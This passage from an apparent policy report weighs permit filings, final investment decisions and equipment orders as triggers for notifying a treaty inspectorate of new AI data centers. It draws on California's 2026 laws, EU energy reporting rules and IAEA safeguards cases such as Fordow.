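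According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), an earlier draft of the bill covered data centers of 500 kilowatts or more, required monthly reports to the commission and asked for water figures with the permit application. The final version raised the size threshold twentyfold and dropped the request for water figures.

Under AB 1577, only the city or county sees the early estimates, and the act doesn't require it to pass them on. The Energy Commission, the closest equivalent to an inspectorate, doesn't receive a report until the power is on. This is a weakness in the act as a model for a treaty, but a treaty could fix it by making each permit office forward a copy within a few days.

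A larger gap arises because AB 1577 requires the early report only with a discretionary application. An approval is discretionary if officials can use judgment about whether or how a project should go ahead. It is ministerial if they must approve any application that meets fixed standards. California Legislature's *SB 887*, an analysis of a related bill, gives the example of a building permit for which an official may only check zoning, structural strength and similar requirements. If a project needs only ministerial approvals, no report is due until energization. The bill could have covered ministerial permits too. AB 2469, a water disclosure act that Newsom also signed in September, restricts the approval of both kinds, according to CalMatters' *AB 2469* (2026).

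### The Imperial County case

When AB 1577 became law, Sebastian Rucci, a lawyer and businessman, had already spent almost two years trying to use the same distinction to avoid environmental review of a data center. He formed Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing in September 2024 and planned a facility of about 950,000 square feet and 330 megawatts, which he would lease to a large technology company. The California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) normally requires public bodies to study a project's effects and take comments before they approve it, and it allows opponents to sue if the study is poor. Ministerial approvals are usually exempt, so Rucci told KPBS that he set out to design a project that officials would have no power to refuse.

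Rucci and a partner looked for industrial land where data centers were already a permitted use, and found about a dozen suitable parcels along one transmission line. He first approached the city of Imperial, but city officials didn't accept that the project could skip the environmental review, and he withdrew the proposal in August 2025. He then took a larger version to the county, for a site just down the street and outside the city limits. County planners agreed that it could skip the review. The county approved his grading application with conditions in November 2025, and in April 2026 its supervisors approved the lot merger and treated the project as exempt from CEQA.

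The city and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, challenged the approvals in court. Judge Brooks Anderholt tentatively ruled on 31 August that the county should have completed an environmental review of the whole project before approving the merger. KPBS's *Court overturns approval of Imperial County data center, order environmental review* (2026) reports that he affirmed this in his final ruling on 9 September.

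Both sides' briefs quote much of the judge's reasoning. The county code lets the county's engineer attach conditions to a grading permit, refuse it or refer it to the supervisors, which the judge took as a sign of discretion. Under state guidelines, a project that needs both ministerial and discretionary approvals counts as discretionary as a whole. The judge also rejected dividing the project into small approvals. He wrote that the grading, the merger, the road closure and the power and water systems all "serve one objective", as quoted in KPBS's *Judge preparing to halt massive Imperial County data center, order environmental review* (2026).

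Rucci's company makes the serious counterargument that the engineer can regulate how a builder moves earth but cannot require a smaller or quieter data center, or one that uses less water. The company also argues that if the power to refuse a grading application that breaks the rules counts as discretion, no grading permit in California is ministerial. Rucci said he would ask for a new trial and then appeal, so the ruling may be overturned.

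A treaty can avoid this argument by covering every application, including those that officials must approve. The court had to decide whether officials could have changed the project, because an environmental study is pointless if they could not, but a notification is useful either way. The judge's view of the project as a single whole is still worth copying, because a developer who files separately for grading, a parcel merger and a substation may never submit a document that obviously describes a data center. The duty to notify should therefore start with the first application for any part of the project.

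By that rule, the county project became notifiable by November 2025 at the latest. If the informal site plan for the city counts, the first notification was due in January 2025, a year before KPBS published its report on the project. But the city proposal never went ahead, the county must restart its approval process, and Rucci says he is already planning data centers elsewhere, farther from homes. His company could therefore send the inspectorate several notifications before it builds anything.

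### How SB 887 closed the route, and Amazon's Gilroy site

The legislature responded with SB 887, which Newsom signed on the same day as AB 1577. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 887* (2026) applies CEQA to "the issuance of entitlements related to the development and operation of a data center", notwithstanding any other law. It also stops agencies from using categorical exemptions, which cover project types the state presumes harmless. Buildings on adjoining land count as one facility if the same party owns or controls them, even when a public road runs between them. Developers who meet strict energy and water standards can get faster court proceedings.

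SB 887 doesn't clearly fix AB 1577. A data center on suitably zoned land now needs an environmental review, but its developer could still argue that the underlying permit is ministerial and that no early energy estimate is due. Rucci's company made a similar point in its brief, citing a state guideline that CEQA gives agencies no powers beyond those they have under other laws. The environmental review would probably disclose much of the same information anyway.

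Amazon's data center in Gilroy shows how much such a review can disclose. KPBS's *New California law requires environmental analysis before data centers can be built* describes Amazon as a developer that had more success than Rucci. The company negotiated with city staff "behind the scenes" for years and began construction with little public input. A legislative analysis concluded that SB 887 prevents developers from doing this. Broadband Breakfast's *Amazon Data Center Approved Without Public Vote in California* (2026) confirms that neither the planning commission nor the city council voted. A single official approved the project on 3 July 2025, according to Gilroy Dispatch's *Residents raise concerns over new data center in Gilroy*.

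Yet the project did have an environmental review. The state's record, CEQAnet's *Gilroy Data Center*, has a file number from November 2022. It names Amazon Data Services as the applicant and describes a 56-acre site with two data center buildings, each drawing up to 49 megawatts. A notice by the City of Gilroy (2024) opened the draft environmental report to public comment for 45 days from 12 August 2024. SB 887 would probably have changed nothing here, since it requires a review and not a vote.

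Residents still felt that the city had not kept them informed. Next 10's *Amazon data center rises in Gilroy* describes a protest at which volunteers collected signatures to end approval by staff alone. The residents' complaint is understandable, because few people search a state database for building projects in their town. But an inspectorate needs only one analyst to search it, and that analyst could have known the builder, the location and the planned power demand about 32 months before the city approved the project.

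The file also shows why the analyst should read past the headline figures. Amazon planned 25 large diesel generators for the first building only, and the second would use a backup technology that was not yet commercially available. An estimate of the site's size based on its diesel generators would have missed half of it.

### Nondisclosure agreements, shell companies and code names

Gilroy's file named Amazon, but developers often try to conceal the company behind a project. One method is a nondisclosure agreement, in which local officials promise not to reveal a developer's name or plans. A study at the University of Mary Washington is the source of a widely repeated count that 25 of 31 Virginia localities had signed such agreements over data centers. The count does not show what share of projects the agreements covered, or for how long, but it suggests that local secrecy was normal in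 the state with the largest concentration of data centers.

A developer can also use a shell company, which has little business of its own and holds land or signs applications for someone else. Even an ordinary project company can have a misleading name. A reader might well expect "Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing" to run a factory, and Rucci did claim that his data center qualified for a separate environmental exemption for advanced manufacturing.

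Code names are the weakest of these disguises. In Minnesota, the developer Ryan Companies planned a data center near Rochester under the name Project Skyway, but opponents still identified the site and the developer. An environmental group sued the developer and the city over the project's environmental review, and a judge temporarily halted construction, according to MPR News' *Judge halts construction of Pine Island’s hyperscale data center* (2026).

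California's 2026 laws only partly reduce this secrecy. SB 887 guarantees that a data center gets an environmental review, with documents that the public can read and comment on. But neither SB 887 nor AB 1577 bans nondisclosure agreements. AB 1577 also bars agencies from using its reports to disclose a particular customer's energy consumption, and the Energy Commission will publish only anonymized totals. Other disclosure laws still apply.

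This kind of confidentiality is compatible with a treaty as long as the inspectorate has access to the information. National laws could void any promise to withhold information from the inspectorate while still allowing promises to withhold it from rivals and the press. Without such a rule, a town official who forwarded an application to the inspectorate might be in breach of contract.

### Whether a filing without the end user is enough

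The end user is the company that will run its computations in the facility, and it may differ from the landowner, the builder and the operator. Reports under AB 1577 identify the "owner or operator" but not the end user. The act defines the owner or operator as whoever oversees the daily running of the whole facility, regardless of who rents space or places equipment there.

This is enough for most of what an inspectorate does before a data center opens. It can examine the floor plan, arrange access and estimate the power demand without knowing whose chips will be installed. Often the developer doesn't know either. Rucci planned to lease his building to a technology company that he did not name. At Abilene, the user of the planned expansion changed from OpenAI to Microsoft. If a notification had to name an end user to be valid, developers without tenants could lawfully put off notifying the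 inspectorate.

There are two reasons to ask for the tenant's name anyway. Without it, an inspectorate cannot tell when one company has rented five sites from five landlords. The tenant may also determine whether a general-use building holds AI chips at all.

A filing can therefore serve as a first notification without naming the end user, if it identifies the site, the expected power demand and a legal person responsible for both. The developer should also have to declare either that it has no agreement with a user or that it has one and will give the name to the inspectorate in confidence. If the developer declares that it has no agreement, a lease signed before that date would prove the declaration false, whereas the inspectorate could not prove a false statement if the form merely let the developer leave the user's name blank.

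### When the government is the builder

Everything so far assumes that the builder and the permit office are separate. A government that builds its own data center may already own the land, perhaps on a military base, so there is no purchase to report. It may also be exempt from local planning rules or able to issue its own permit.

California's laws treat public facilities leniently. AB 1577 exempts publicly owned facilities, publicly funded research facilities and publicly funded national security facilities from both the early estimates and the later reports. SB 887 lets similar facilities keep using categorical exemptions. Its general rule has no such exception, but it applies when an entitlement is issued, so it doesn't cover a project by an agency that needs no entitlement. These choices are reasonable in laws about electricity planning and local nuisance, but in a treaty they would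 exempt the data centers that other parties are likely to fear most.

Deleting the exemptions would not be enough, because a state that requires no permit for its own buildings would never pass the milestone and could skip notification without breaking the rule. The treaty could name a substitute, such as the first official document that assigns a site to the project, but the government writes and dates that document and keeps it in its own files, perhaps in secret. An inspector could not prove the document's date, just as one could not prove the date of a private board's vote.

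A permit record is good evidence when the office that holds it has no stake in the project. If the office answers to the builder, or to a ministry that wants the data center finished quietly, it can backdate the file, seal it or never open one. This can happen even with a private builder, if its government wants to help it hide the project. The inspectorate then needs a trigger that it can observe from outside the country.

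## Final investment decision

A final investment decision (FID) is easier to hide than a permit, because a few people can make it in private. A government can seal or backdate a permit file, but the file still passes through an office that handles other business. Even so, the European Union once required notice of energy projects at FID, and nuclear inspectors use a similar rule. An FID is a useful trigger because it separates projects that someone intends to finish from those still being explored.

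### What makes a decision final

*Regulation (EU) No 256/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), which covered infrastructure such as power stations and pipelines, defined a final investment decision (FID) as a decision by an undertaking to "definitively earmark funds for the investment phase of a project". An undertaking is any private or public person or body that decides on or carries out investment projects. The investment phase is when construction takes place and the builder incurs capital costs. Feasibility studies, technical studies and license applications belong to the earlier planning phase.

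The start of spending does not mark the boundary between the phases, because the regulation lists "incurring capital costs" as part of the planning phase too. A developer who has bought land and paid deposits on transformers may still not have taken an FID, so evidence of heavy spending would not prove that the developer had made the decision.

An approval in principle is weaker than a final investment decision because the board has not committed the construction money and can still refuse it. A board that likes a proposal may fund design work and tell its managers to keep negotiating with the utility and return with a firm price.

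A developer can announce a project before making a final investment decision, after making one, or without ever making one. Developers announce campuses partly to attract tenants and lenders, and a company that has made the decision may say nothing publicly for a year.

Financial close is the date when the lenders have signed and the borrower has met the conditions for drawing on the loan. It leaves better evidence than a vote because the banks and their lawyers keep copies of the documents. But a company that pays for a data center with its own cash, as the richest cloud companies can, never reaches financial close.

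The word "definitively" creates a loophole when a board attaches conditions to its decision. Suppose the board votes to build a campus if its own chief engineer approves the final drawings. On a strict reading, the board has not definitively earmarked anything until he does, and he could delay his approval while crews pour the foundations. A treaty should instead treat the decision as made on the day managers have authority to spend on construction, whatever conditions remain.

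### The argument for FID, tested on two awkward builders

The argument for using FID as the trigger has three premises:

1. An FID marks a real commitment, so few notified projects will fail.
2. It comes before most of the spending, so the builder can still change the project cheaply.
3. It leaves a record, so inspectors can establish afterwards whether it happened and when.

All three are plausible for a company whose board votes once on a single building, but less so for a company that releases money in phases or a state that has no board.

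A final investment decision (FID) is hard to date when a board releases money in stages. Suppose a company plans a campus of four halls for $12 billion. Its board releases $300 million for land, design and transformers, then $2.7 billion for the first hall, then $3 billion for each of the others as the company finds tenants. If "the project" means the campus, the board completes its FID only with the last release, when the first hall may have been running for years. If it means a single hall, the FID comes with the second release, but the notification would cover only a quarter of what the company wants to build. If the treaty's size threshold lies between one hall and four, the board may never hold a single vote that commits funds to a notifiable facility.

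The $2.7 billion release is still a serious commitment to the first hall, which may go ahead even if the company pauses the rest, as happened at Microsoft's Fairwater site. The duty to notify should therefore start when a company first releases construction money for any part of a site whose planned total exceeds the threshold. The company should state in the notification which part is funded and which is only planned.

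In a state project, the equivalent of an FID may be a president's order, a minister's signature or a transfer of funds that the legislature budgeted for something else. The EU definition covers public bodies, but a legislature that renews budgets annually rarely earmarks funds definitively. A state can also be sincerely committed to a project and still build it very slowly. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2009) records that Iran planned to start building a power reactor at Darkhovin in 2011 and commission it in 2015. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) describes the plant as still in the early stages of construction. Inspectors who had prepared for 2015 would have wasted their effort, even if the reactor eventually runs and the plan proves not to have been a false alarm.

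The final investment decision probably precedes most of the spending on an AI data center, because the chips usually cost more than the building and owners buy many of them late. But having a large chip budget left to spend doesn't make a finished floor plan easier to change. In the phased example, the company has already settled the site and much of the design with its first $300 million. A state may have even less left to decide, because it can put computers into a bunker that its army dug years ago for another purpose.

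*Record.* Board minutes are dated, and the directors of a listed company would risk a great deal by falsifying them. Auditors and lenders may also hold copies. The founder of a private company, however, can decide by telephone, without minutes. A company that spends in phases leaves many records, but none of them has to be labeled "final". If a state is building the data center, its order to proceed is no better as evidence than a permit it issues to itself. Even an honest record is unlikely to reveal a breach, though it can prove one, because inspectors would ask for it only after they suspected something.

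### How the EU rule worked

The duty under Regulation 256/2014 applied to listed types of project once the builder had made a final investment decision or started construction or decommissioning. The list set size thresholds, including 100 megawatts for thermal and nuclear generators, 20 megawatts for wind farms and 10 megawatts for solar installations. It excluded pipelines and storage tanks for military purposes.

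Every two years from 2015, companies told their national governments before 1 June how each project had stood on 31 March. The governments then sent figures to the European Commission by 31 July, including the capacity planned or under construction, its type, its energy source and the probable year of commissioning.

The governments normally sent the Commission national totals of the companies' figures, except for cross-border transmission projects, which they reported individually and with locations. The totals protected commercial secrets and suited the rule's purpose, which was to show whether Europe would have enough energy infrastructure. An inspectorate could do little with a statement that a country has two gigawatts of data centers under construction. It would need their addresses, so a treaty would have to protect commercial secrets by keeping the reports confidential instead of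 combining them.

Governments could also submit estimates for projects without an FID if construction was due to start within five years, or for closures due within three years. This let the Commission learn of early plans without requiring every company to report its ideas. A similar option in a treaty might bring in useful information from cooperative states, but a reluctant state could decline to report without breaching the treaty.

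The two-year cycle could remove most of the advance warning that an FID provides. A project decided on 31 March 2015 had to be included in the figures due four months later. One decided a day later didn't have to be reported until 31 July 2017, after 28 months. If decisions are spread evenly over the two years, the average delay is 16 months. In the invented example, operation begins 18 months after FID, so the average notification would arrive only two months before the facility began operating. An inspectorate that needs 12 months to prepare would be ready in time only for projects decided in the last two months before a cut-off date, or one project in twelve.

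### Why the EU repealed it

The EU collected reports in 2011, 2013 and 2015, at first under an earlier regulation that the Court of Justice annulled in 2012 for having the wrong legal basis. *Regulation (EU) 2018/1504 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) repealed the reporting duty because it overlapped heavily with what governments already reported to the European networks of electricity and gas transmission operators. The data collected were often poor, and the Commission could get the information elsewhere, for example from ten-year network plans and company reports.

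The European Parliament's *Investment projects in energy infrastructure* summarizes an earlier Commission assessment that raised similar complaints. Governments had often sent incomplete data and had substantially underreported wind and solar projects. Commission staff already worried that the notifications might take more effort than they were worth.

None of these complaints is about FID. The duplication arose because the energy sector already had bodies that collected investment plans from across Europe. No international body does this for AI data centers, so a treaty would start with less overlap, although it should still accept copies of national filings. The two-year cycle wasn't a stated reason for the repeal either, and it was probably frequent enough for studying energy supply. Such a long cycle would be a serious fault in a treaty, but drafters can avoid it by requiring notice within,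 say, 14 days of the decision.

The poor data are harder to explain. The gaps seem more likely to come from wind and solar having many small builders. Companies may instead have disagreed about when a decision was final, but neither EU document mentions this.

The repeal does not vindicate FID. A company that kept quiet about its decision still had to report once construction started, so it gained little by lying, and the Commission had no particular reason to check the date of a board vote. The EU experience therefore provides almost no evidence on whether an FID trigger would work against builders with something to hide, such as those nuclear inspectors have had to deal with.

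### Why nuclear inspectors moved to the decision date

A state that accepts IAEA inspections must give the agency design information for each new nuclear facility. The main agreement requires this information "as early as possible" before nuclear material arrives. Code 3.1 of a more detailed document, the Subsidiary Arrangements, sets the exact timing.

Acton (2009), in *Iran Violated International Obligations on Qom Facility*, quotes the 1976 version of the rule, under which a state had to report a facility "normally no later than 180 days" before it was due to receive nuclear material. This gave the IAEA too little time to prepare its inspections, so the agency changed the rule in the early 1990s. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2024), in *Analysis of the IAEA's Iran NPT Safeguards Report*, write that, in the inspectors' experience, a plant could be essentially operational six months before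 its material arrived.

The old rule also let the owner of an unreported enrichment plant say that notice was not due yet. According to the IAEA's 2009 report, late notice leaves less time to plan and reduces confidence that a state has no other facilities under construction.

The IAEA's *Subsidiary Arrangement* (2017), a model text for agreements with individual states, sets out the current timetable.

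| When | What the state provides |
|---|---|
| As soon as it decides to construct the facility or to authorize construction, whichever is earlier | Preliminary design information |
| Early in project definition, preliminary design, construction and commissioning | Further information as the design develops |
| At least 180 days before construction starts | A completed questionnaire based on preliminary construction plans |
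| At least 180 days before nuclear material first arrives | A completed questionnaire based on the facility as built |

The words "or to authorize" cover private builders. If a company wants to build a reactor, the state's duty can start when the state gives permission, even if the company has not yet committed its money. The model also lets a state and the IAEA agree on a later date for a questionnaire that the state cannot complete in time, but it has no such provision for the preliminary information.

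That first notice has to be brief because much of the design may not exist yet. In Hansard (1993), a British minister objected to a related European proposal that would have required design information nine months before construction, saying that much of it might not be available by then. An FID notice for a data center could reasonably contain the site, the planned power, the responsible company and an expected opening date, with the drawings to follow.

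A decision trigger can also cover conversions, which may involve no land purchase or groundbreaking. Draft regulations from the UK government (2026) would require the operator of a nuclear facility to declare preliminary design information as soon as it decides to change the facility's purpose or type. A similar clause in a data center treaty would have applied to the factory that became Colossus 1.

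The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues lets a state declare a new hall about two weeks before its chips ship. The IAEA abandoned a similar rule for nuclear plants that gave it about six months' notice, which was too little. The comparison isn't exact, because nuclear plants take longer to build than data centers and their inspectors may need more preparation. Even so, it would be surprising if two weeks were enough for data centers.

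### Fordow and the date of a decision

Fordow is a uranium enrichment plant that Iran built inside a mountain near Qom. Iran accepted the new Code 3.1 in February 2003. In March 2007 it told the IAEA that it was returning to the old version, and the IAEA replied that a state cannot change the arrangements by itself.

On 21 September 2009, Iran told the IAEA in a letter that it had decided to build a new enrichment plant and that construction was under way. Inspectors visited in late October and found construction at an advanced stage, with mounting pads and piping for about 3,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, but no centrifuges yet.

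The inspectors then asked when Iran had decided to build the plant. The evidence in the IAEA report points to several dates.

| Evidence | Date | Time until Iran's notice |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images of the first construction at the site | 2002 | About 7 years |
| Start of design work, as alleged by other states | 2006 | 33 to 45 months |
| Iran's account of when its atomic energy organization received the site | Second half of 2007 | 21 to 27 months |

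Iran's date was convenient because it fell after the March 2007 letter. By then, in Iran's view, only the 180-day rule applied, and the plant was not due to operate until 2011, so Iran could present its notice as early. Acton points out that a start before March 2007 would have been an obvious breach.

The satellite images could not settle the matter because they showed when the tunnel was dug but not what it was for. Iran said the tunnel was one of several shelters it had prepared for various organizations in case of attack, and that it had assigned this one to enrichment later. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility* cites a diplomatic source who said Iran also pointed to the layout as evidence. Iran's plant at Natanz linked centrifuges in groups of 164, but Fordow was to use groups of about 190. Iranian officials said they had changed the number to fit the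 available space, which in their view showed that nobody had designed the tunnel for enrichment. An outsider could hardly disprove this, although a builder might also change an earlier design for other reasons.

The IAEA asked to see the original drawings and speak to the project manager and designers. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) reports that by November 2015 Iran had still not supplied all the information about the decision. The date was still unclear in September 2026, 17 years after the notice.

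The IAEA avoided the problem by accepting Iran's date for the sake of argument. Even if Iran had decided in the second half of 2007, it had waited about two years to report, although the rule required immediate notice. Ford (2009) likewise argues in *More Iranian Safeguards Violations* that the notice was late on any of the dates.

This reasoning worked because Iran had named a decision date so long before its notice. Claiming to have decided in August 2009 would have avoided the problem, but nobody would have believed it, since builders don't fit out a mountain for 3,000 centrifuges in a month. The progress of the work limits how recently a builder can plausibly claim to have decided. This limit is much looser for a data center in a converted warehouse, because the owner could say that the power supply was for a factory and that the board chose AI only last month.

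The consequences were also mild. The IAEA's governing board called the late notice inconsistent with the Subsidiary Arrangements in a resolution circulated by the United Nations (2009), but it made no formal finding of noncompliance. Part of the difficulty was that the rule was in the Subsidiary Arrangements, not the main agreement. Months before Iran disclosed Fordow, the IAEA's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009) had addressed Iran's refusal to follow the new rule elsewhere. The adviser found it hard to call this a breach of the main agreement, because that agreement's vague wording had been compatible with the old rule for about two decades. The drafters of an AI treaty can avoid this problem by putting the trigger in the treaty itself.

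### What the IR-360 excavation proved

The IAEA has had a stronger case when a builder's visible acts showed that it had decided to build. In November 2023 the head of Iran's atomic energy organization said that excavation for the main building of a planned reactor, the IR-360, would begin "in the coming days". According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2024), commercial satellite images showed the excavation in early December, and on 5 February 2024 the agency asked Iran for updated design information under the new Code 3.1. Iran replied two days later that it had suspended that rule and would provide the information "in due time".

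Albright and colleagues treat the start of construction as a violation of the decision rule, and so does *Iran Failed to Declare New Nuclear Facility, IAEA Reports* (2024), a brief by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. A state that is digging the foundations of a reactor has already decided to build one, so nobody in this exchange had to find a signed order or argue about its date.

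The IR-360 was not a secret project, however. It appears to be the 360-megawatt reactor at Darkhovin for which Iran had supplied preliminary information in 2009, which is presumably why the IAEA asked for an update. The "Iran Hormoz" power plants, described in the same report, are a clearer example. Iran's atomic energy organization announced on its website that construction was starting "by order of the president", and satellite images showed work at the site. Based on both, the IAEA requested preliminary design information.

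Official statements can be enough to show that design information is due, even before any excavation. In 2009, the IAEA's legal adviser concluded that Iran's design information for Darkhovin was already due, based on public remarks by Iranian officials that the government had decided to build. Such statements are useful when a government is proud of its reactors, but a government hiding a data center will not make them.

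### Acts that should count as proof

A treaty with an FID trigger therefore needs a list of outward acts that count as proof of the decision. The builder would have to notify when it decides, and the inspectorate would presume that it had decided no later than the first of these acts:

- a company or official states publicly that the facility will be built;
- lenders sign a loan for its construction;
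- a government assigns money or a prepared site to it;
- the builder signs a major supply contract or starts construction, as the treaty defines those events.

Developers should be able to challenge the presumption in some cases. They often announce projects they have not funded, and a developer that has done so should be able to show inspectors minutes recording that its board postponed the vote. But once construction of a known data center has begun, for example with the pouring of foundations, the presumption should be conclusive, even if the builder produces a memo that calls the project provisional.

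Fordow suggests that the presumption also has to cover purpose. If a builder puts AI chips into a structure that nobody has used for anything else, the inspectorate could presume that the structure was for AI from the start unless the builder proves otherwise. The owner of a former factory could easily do so with old tax records and photographs. An honest owner of an unused tunnel would find it difficult and might sometimes fail, so the penalty for late notice alone should probably be modest.

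The inspectorate can also ask builders to confirm that they have not decided to build any undeclared data centers. After Iran disclosed Fordow, the IAEA asked it to confirm that it had not decided to construct or authorize any other undeclared nuclear facility. States and large developers could sign a similar statement about data centers every year. If an unreported site were found later, a loan agreement or set of drawings from before the signature would prove that the statement was false, as well as that the notice was late.

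A notice of a decision is little use unless it gives the location. On 12 June 2025 Iran notified the IAEA of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The agency planned to visit the next day but canceled when Israel's attacks on Iran began. In February 2026 the IAEA still didn't know precisely where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

One could object that if visible acts supply all the proof, the treaty might as well use them as the trigger instead of the investment decision. This is largely right for a builder who reports only what outsiders can prove, because the inspectorate will get no warning before the first visible act.

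An honest builder would report at the decision, though. In the invented example, this gives the inspectorate three more months of notice than a groundbreaking trigger would, but adds two false alarms. The gain in practice is uncertain, and it may be close to nothing for a builder as fast as xAI. Even then, the decision rule would put a builder who breaks ground without having notified in breach from the first day of work. Under a groundbreaking trigger, the duty to notify would only begin that day, and the builder could keep building unreported for whatever filing period the treaty allowed.

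## Equipment orders

When a developer orders large equipment such as a transformer, the supplier, often in another country, knows about it, whereas a board can commit money to a data center in private. In the invented example, using equipment orders as the trigger also gave the inspectorate a year of usable warning with only nine false alarms. But real orders vary a lot. Some equipment takes years to arrive but could be for almost any large building, while AI chips have an obvious purpose but usually come last.

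### What developers order and how long it takes

An order could be for electrical and cooling equipment, on-site generation or AI chips. The transformer and switchgear times in the next table are averages from the second quarter of 2025 by the energy research firm Wood Mackenzie, taken from Power Magazine and the firm's *Making the connection* (2025). The turbine date comes from Jaffe (2026).

| Order | Delivery time | Suppliers | Evidence of an AI data center |
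|---|---|---|---|
| Large power transformers | 128 weeks (29 months) | Many, in several countries | Weak |
| Switchgear, which controls and cuts off power | 44 weeks (10 months) | Many | Weak |
| Step-up transformers, which raise a generator's voltage | 144 weeks (33 months) | Many | Weak |
| Large gas turbines | GE Vernova now schedules deliveries for 2031 | Three main manufacturers | Weak, unless the buyer is a data center developer |
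| AI chips | Depends on the buyer's place in the queue | A few designers, mostly sharing one manufacturer | Strong |

Some buyers wait even longer. In May, pv magazine (2026) reported that PwC analysts estimated waits of up to four years for high-capacity transformers. Public figures for chillers and backup generators are scarcer.

A 29-month wait is longer than the whole period from land clearing to first operation at three of the five sites in Epoch AI's records. To match Abilene's 16 months with newly made transformers, a developer would have to order them more than a year before clearing the land, so the order would give much earlier warning than groundbreaking. This does not apply to developers who already have transformers in a warehouse, or who start with temporary turbines, as xAI did at Colossus 1.

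Transformer orders are poor evidence of an AI data center, because utilities, factories and power plants need transformers too. Utility Dive reports that hyperscale data centers, the very large ones that serve cloud companies, had ordered $900 million of electrical equipment from the US manufacturer GE Vernova since January 2025. GE Vernova (2025) reported that its backlog of such equipment grew by $6.5 billion in the first nine months of that year. Currency changes aside, new orders were at least as large as that growth, so these data centers probably accounted for no more than about a seventh of them. A utility, rather than the developer, may also order the transformers for a data center's substation, so the trigger would have to cover equipment that anyone orders for the facility.

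Gas turbines have fewer manufacturers. Jaffe lists backlogs of 116 gigawatts at GE Vernova, 69 at Siemens Energy and 35 for Mitsubishi's large turbines. An inspectorate could ask all three companies for their customer lists but would mostly find power companies, only some of which will sell the electricity to data centers.

The purpose of AI chips is rarely in doubt, and their supply chain is narrow. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The difficulty is timing, because developers often order the chips when the building is well under way, and chip delivery is the last step before operation.

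### Reservations and orders

When a factory has years of work ahead of it, buyers may pay for a reservation, which holds a place in its production schedule before they order anything. A cancellable order commits the buyer to particular equipment at an agreed price, but the buyer can withdraw for a fee. Under a non-cancellable order, the buyer owes the price even if it abandons the project.

Published backlogs can combine firm orders with reservations. GE Vernova's 116-gigawatt turbine backlog consists of 53 gigawatts of firm orders and 63 gigawatts of reservations, according to Turbomachinery Magazine (2026). The combined total was 62 gigawatts in September 2025. The company turned 10 gigawatts of reservations into firm orders in one quarter, so many of the buyers are serious, but that figure doesn't show how many reservations lapse. If reservations had triggered notification, the inspectorate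 could have received a large number of notices in 2026 without knowing how many of the turbines would be installed.

The next table extends the invented example, in which 36 facilities eventually operate and the inspectorate needs 12 months to prepare. The row for cancellable orders repeats the earlier figures for equipment orders, and the other two rows use new invented figures.

| Trigger | Notifications | Completion rate | False alarms | Lead time (months) | Usable warning (months) |
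|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reservation | 55 | 65% | 19 | 30 | 18 |
| Cancellable order | 45 | 80% | 9 | 24 | 12 |
| Non-cancellable order | 39 | 92% | 3 | 17 | 5 |

Moving the trigger from cancellable orders to reservations adds six months of warning for each of the 36 facilities, or 216 facility-months, but also adds ten false alarms. The change is worthwhile if the inspectorate would accept one more false alarm in return for 21.6 more facility-months of warning. Waiting for non-cancellable orders instead removes six false alarms but loses 252 facility-months of warning, or 42 for each false alarm avoided.

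These rates would change over time. Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap* says that long waits force developers and utilities to secure production slots further in advance, which leads to delays and cancellations. A shortage therefore lengthens an order's lead time and lowers its completion rate. It also makes a non-cancellable order a weaker commitment, because a buyer who abandons the project can resell the scarce transformers.

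Developers could also easily postpone a trigger limited to non-cancellable orders by negotiating a right to cancel until the equipment ships, with a fee so high that they would never use it. The duty to notify should start when the developer signs the order, whatever the cancellation terms. Reservations should count only if they name a site, since many buyers reserve equipment before choosing a site.

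### Euratom's notice before the first contract

European nuclear law already ties notice to supplier contracts. Article 41 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), usually called the Euratom Treaty, requires companies to tell the European Commission about new nuclear installations, replacements and conversions above certain sizes. Under Article 42, a company must do this at least three months before it signs its first supplier contracts or, if it does the work with its own resources, three months before the work begins. The Commission discusses the project with the company and gives its views to the national government.

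Requiring notice three months before the equipment contract is signed would give more warning while keeping the order as the trigger. In the invented example, it would raise the lead time for equipment orders from 24 months to 27, the same as for permit filing. It should cause far fewer false alarms than permit filing, because most developers who are three months from signing with a supplier intend to go ahead. Breaches would also be easy to identify, since a contract dated 1 June proves that notice was due by 1 March. The drawback is that an honest developer who hears of a spare factory slot and needs to sign quickly would have to give it up or break the rule. A data center treaty could avoid this by letting developers give early notice that they intend to buy, without naming the supplier.

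Without the rule for companies that use their own resources, a company with its own workshops and construction crews might never have to give notice, because it might never sign a supplier contract. But the rule is more lenient on such a company than on one that buys its equipment. The buyer may have to report a year or more before anyone works on the site, while the self-builder can wait until three months before work starts. Article 42 also does not specify whether "the work" means making the equipment or building on the site. A treaty should name both and use whichever starts first.

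Companies do send these notices. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 1209/2000* (2000) provides a standard form and requires a further notice whenever the project changes. For instance, the Commission was notified of amendments to the construction contract for Paks II, a pair of Russian-designed reactors in Hungary, according to World Nuclear News' *EC outlines approval grounds for Paks II contract amendments*. The notices are also one of the main sources for the Commission's estimate, in its *Nuclear Illustrative Programme presented under Article 40 of the Euratom Treaty* (2026), that large reactors in the EU will have a capacity of 109 gigawatts in 2050.

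The Commission's answer can come after the contract, however. Hungary's project company signed the Paks II construction contract on 9 December 2014, according to *Commission Decision (EU) 2017/2112* (2017). World Nuclear News' *Hungary meets Euratom Treaty objectives for Paks II* reports that Hungary received the Commission's favorable view in September 2015. Hungary could still have sent its notice on time and waited a year for the reply. Articles 41 to 43 require the company to notify the Commission, but not to wait for an answer. A nine-month delay does little harm for a reactor that takes a decade to build, but xAI got Colossus 2 running in less than nine months.

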